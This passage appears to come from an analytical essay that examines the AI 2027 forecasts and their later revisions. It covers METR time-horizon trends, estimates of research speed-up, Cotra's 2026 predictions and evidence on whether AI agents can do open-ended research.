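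The authors' median forecasts were later than that. Co-author Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence) had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat leading human experts at nearly any kind of mental work. Their models made 2027 one of the most likely years for automated coding, but when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year falls well before its median. Several newspapers later compared the 2025 forecast's most likely year with a newer median, which exaggerated how far the authors had moved.

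### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

The scenario's first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods to estimate when this milestone would be reached.

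The simpler method extends METR's trend. Jurkovic and Lifland started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and guessed the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Both used a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7 months METR found for 2019 to 2025 and the 2.5 to 3.5 months in smaller, more recent samples. They also gave a 40 to 45% chance that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

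The table applies these inputs from March 2025, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | End of 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | End of 2028 |

If doublings keep getting shorter at that rate, even infinitely many take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so AI reaches any horizon by the end of 2028. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on this assumption and little on the required horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic supported the assumption with METR's faster recent trend and with the impression that, for people, a two-month task is only slightly harder than a one-month task. They conceded that this may not be true of AI.

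Their full model gave both forecasters a median of 2027, earlier than most dates in the table, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up its own development. In December 2025 they disclosed a programming mistake that had exaggerated this effect. In their example, AI should have made research 1.87 times as fast by the halfway point, but the code used a figure of 3.06. The mistake had moved the median by about nine months.

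The more elaborate method starts from RE-Bench, where an S-curve fitted to the record scores predicted that AI would match the best human on the benchmark's eight-hour tasks in 2026. Lifland, Jurkovic and professional forecasters from FutureSearch then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would separate that result from a superhuman coder. They had fairly good data on two of the gaps between them, the growth of time horizons and the fall in AI's cost. They relied mostly on judgment for the others: large codebases, work without ready-made feedback, several projects at once, company-specific skills, and anything they had overlooked.

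| Forecaster | Gaps with better data (months) | Other gaps (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 22 | 11 |
| Lifland | 25 | 18 |
| FutureSearch | 26 | 48 |

The totals are approximate because they are sums of medians, but they nearly agree where there were trends to extend and differ more than fourfold elsewhere. FutureSearch's median date was 2032, and the other two were 2027 and 2028.

The judgment behind these forecasts could be loose, as in the estimates for working without feedback. Lifland guessed that removing RE-Bench's automatic scoring would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work is much harder to evaluate, and then by 10 to 50%, because AI would already have solved part of the problem. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months, and took 6 as his median. Jurkovic had some data showing that AI had reached its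 best success rates on METR's messier tasks 7 to 15 months later than on the tidier ones. His median was still only 3 months, partly because he expected AI to have closed about half the gap by then.

### From coder to researcher

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) then estimated how long it would take to get from the superhuman coder to an AI system as good as the best human researcher. They first imagined people doing all the work, with no help from the new AI and no additional computing power.

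| What separates the coder from the researcher | Probability | Time with human work only |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 |
| New training tasks that need no more computing power | 25% | 2 years |
| New training tasks that need much more computing power | 30% | About 5 years |
| An unsolved scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years |

They summarized this as a 15% chance of no gap and, if there is a gap, a median length of 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

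No measurement supports the 15%. One reason given for it is Moravec's paradox, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. But that is equally a reason to think research could be much harder to automate than it looks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland applied an interval from games to the scientific problem. They wrote that researchers had gone from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, in "about a decade", and concluded that such barriers take years to overcome but not decades. The interval was actually about six years, because EfficientZero came out in 2021. That makes five years look reasonable, but the comparison is weak for other reasons. Both programs had a score to learn from, but the difficulty of scoring research is one of the suspected barriers. Researchers also had more computing power every year, which the imagined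 scenario rules out. The comparison also leaves out any barriers that researchers have not yet overcome.

The four years then shrink to a few months, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the superhuman coder to make research 5 times as fast and the superhuman researcher 25 times. If the speed-up grows exponentially from a to b while AI crosses a gap of G years, the crossing takes

$$t = G\,\frac{1/a-1/b}{\ln(b/a)} = 4\times\frac{0.2-0.04}{1.61} \approx 0.4 \text{ years}$$

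The simulation gave a median gap of 0.3 years, counting the 15% chance of no gap. With speed-ups of 2 and 5 instead, the same four years take 16 months.

The fivefold speed-up is itself a judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding would become about 100 times as fast, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. If a share f of research time is coding, and the stages follow one another strictly, making coding 100 times as fast speeds up the whole by

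$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/100}$$

This is about 2 if coding takes half the time, and reaches 5 only if coding takes 81%. They argued that companies would reorganize their work to lose less time to the slow stages. This is plausible, but nobody has tried it with a superhuman coder. The 25 came in large part from surveys of AI researchers.

The intervals for later steps are so wide that the authors are effectively admitting they don't know how much work those steps would take. The 80% interval for the last step, to superintelligence, runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human work. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer to each forecast that it relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

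### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

That same month, *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) replaced the two forecasts with a single model. It still extends METR's trend, but as a function of computing power and algorithm quality, whose growth can slow down or speed up. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

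About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before it automates coding. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. The new model assumes that further improvements get harder to find, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Another year came from treating experiments as a limit on research, separate from labor. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added a fourth year, and new estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow, added the fifth. Most of the change therefore came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

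The new model separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It bases its estimate of how fast AI's taste will improve on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. In AI Impacts' cases, that took from 3 to almost 50 years. In the model's median case, better taste alone doesn't cause runaway progress, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

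Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend. He didn't know whether automating coding would take an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. When he assumed plain exponential growth and kept his other inputs the same, his forecast for automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved back to earlier dates. The milestone was now an "automated coder", reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the faster trend since 2024, so they shortened their estimate of the trend's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus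 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that cut brings the milestone forward by about six months.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecasts changed only slightly in August, but their basis changed a lot. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. In a simple version of their method, U is the uplift today, U<sub>AC</sub> the uplift at which AI could replace all the engineers, and T the doubling time of U − 1:

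$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U-1} = 5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

These are Kokotajlo's median inputs, and they give a date of about May 2028. A threshold of 20 is less arbitrary than the "one year of work" used with time horizons, but nobody knows today's uplift. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was roughly a lower bound, and starting from that value makes the wait 44 months.

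The five-month doubling time rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift (U) rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At face value, U − 1 doubled every two months. But the 1.25 was the median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so they may not be comparable. The authors lengthened the doubling time to correct for an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

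They also forecast automated coding from AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be from three independent measurements, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before settling on his inputs. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians also remain years apart. When a reader pointed out that they weren't converging, Lifland agreed in the comments on the August update that this was "somewhat concerning".

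### How the forecasts have done so far

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion, but its valuation and the speed-up of AI research were behind.

The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the project had published, which contained a mistake.

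The AI Futures Project had predicted that AI would be making AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Its estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. Time horizons kept pace with a typical run of the project's model, but their supposed effect on research did not. This is consistent with the benchmark trend carrying over only partly to research, but the original estimate of the effect could also have been bad.

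By August the grade had risen to between 70 and 90%, and Lifland and colleagues used 75% as a central figure. At that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the improvement may come from dropping old predictions, including the ones for benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress on SWE-bench Verified had been slow. They also clarified that their forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a date missed because governments slowed AI down won't count against them.

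None of this tests the step from coder to researcher, which in the scenario happens in 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a forecast that failed in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 because recent growth had been faster. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her forecast.

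By early March she considered it much too conservative, and in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she guessed over 100 hours instead. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires doubling about every 3.3 months. Her new guess was far outside her old range, which suggests that the range was too narrow. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, and she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure horizons through the end of the year, so the forecast may never be properly scored.

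According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. We would expect the opposite pattern if good test results rarely led to useful work.

### Engineering without research

The most direct evidence on the gap between coder and researcher comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). It took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

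This design avoids two common weaknesses. The questions were open-ended, so no automatic score could guide the agents, and the graders knew the subject better than ordinary reviewers would. However, the graders may have favored approaches like their own. Two failures are also too few to estimate the overall success rate precisely, and the 95% interval extends up to 84%. The result is more informative about where the agents failed, because they did well at the part of the work that METR's tasks resemble and badly at the part those tasks mostly leave out.

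Some evidence points the other way. In preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. The group had not published the results by the August update. Open-ended research lacks checkable answers, so both findings could be right.

AI companies' own measures mostly cover coding. In one survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speed-up of 2. The AI Futures Project inferred from this a much smaller speed-up for AI research as a whole, since faster coding doesn't make experiments run faster. Even the coding figures may be too high. METR's randomized trial with early-2025 tools found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought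 this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* adds that many developers now run several agents at once, which complicates any measure based on task completion time.

Some forecasters treat software and research separately. The Redwood Research author expects AI to have a time horizon of years to decades on easily checked programming tasks by the end of 2026, but puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%.

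### Emails, parties and weddings

Forecasts for work in general need a further step, which has the least support of any. In April 2025 Lifland got his median for AGI by adding one year to his median for the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Model calculates general abilities from research abilities, using a conversion its developers call very rough.

The paper also considers a forecast that doesn't depend on tests. Leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Revenue at least measures work that somebody paid for, but the paper notes that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector leveled off.

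Anson Ho argued in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that the automation of jobs might lag behind AI's performance on tests because AI lacks the context it needs. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, yet AI with a one-hour horizon on software tasks hadn't taken over email. Ho looked at emails he had received and found that the writing was rarely the difficult part. The AI would have needed to know what people had said in earlier conversations, what he was working on and what he wanted. Providing this context might require recording people's meetings, which would create privacy and security problems.

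Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 cover some of this ground. In January she chose an easier task, with about an 80% chance of success by the end of the year, and a harder one, with about 20%, in each of five fields. She scored them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: achieved | Paper for a top journal: ambiguous |
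| Playing games | A video game, as well as a ten-year-old: achieved | A strategy card game, like a top player after 50 hours: not achieved |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour story game: probably achieved | A very good story game or text adventure: not achieved |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not achieved |
| Organizing | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far from achieved |

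Overall she thought AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

The two organizing tasks and the journal paper are the most like jobs. AI seemed to have every skill needed to organize the party, but she found no documented case of an AI agent combining them. She was sure that nobody had automated wedding planning, because it would be profitable and she would have heard about it. It was unclear whether AI could write the journal paper. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough.

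### A delay or a different skill?

Forecasters who agree about benchmark results can still disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Epoch AI cites Lifland and the company Mechanize, who differ mainly in how much they trust benchmarks as a sign of progress toward human-level AI.

Those who expect only a delay can point out that much of coding is also hard to score. For example, no test can establish that a program does what a scientist intended. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that any training method that produces a superhuman coder will have to handle such tasks, and may then work for research with some changes. Kokotajlo adds that AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years.

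Cotra argues that very long tasks may be easier for AI to do than they look. Debugging one program is really a one-hour task, because several people can't usefully divide it, but a project that takes many months is mostly a collection of tasks that take weeks. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project while others did the pieces. She doubts this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Ho raises a stronger objection, that if work divided so easily, automating every one-second task would automate the whole economy. It wouldn't, because doing each piece requires knowing about the others.

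The other view is that research needs abilities that longer software tasks don't develop. Kokotajlo himself finds it especially plausible that AI struggles to learn continually on the job and to learn from little data. He doubts that AI needs either ability to speed up research dramatically, because companies could train it on far more varied tasks. The abilities Cotra names are research judgment and creativity. In January she still gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research in 2026, and a 5% chance that it would match top experts across the board, according to Planned Obsolescence.

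The shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* are consistent with both views so far. They count somewhat against the 15% case, in which the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, because today's agents are much further along in engineering than in research. But these agents aren't superhuman coders, and the gap could close before they are.

Repeating the evaluations would help to decide whether research needs a separate trend from engineering. Jurkovic's comparison of messy and tidy tasks gave a lag of 7 to 15 months. If research questions lag behind the related engineering by the same amount, agents should make substantial progress on such questions by about October 2027. If agents can do far longer engineering projects by then but still make no progress on the research questions, forecasters will need the separate trend.
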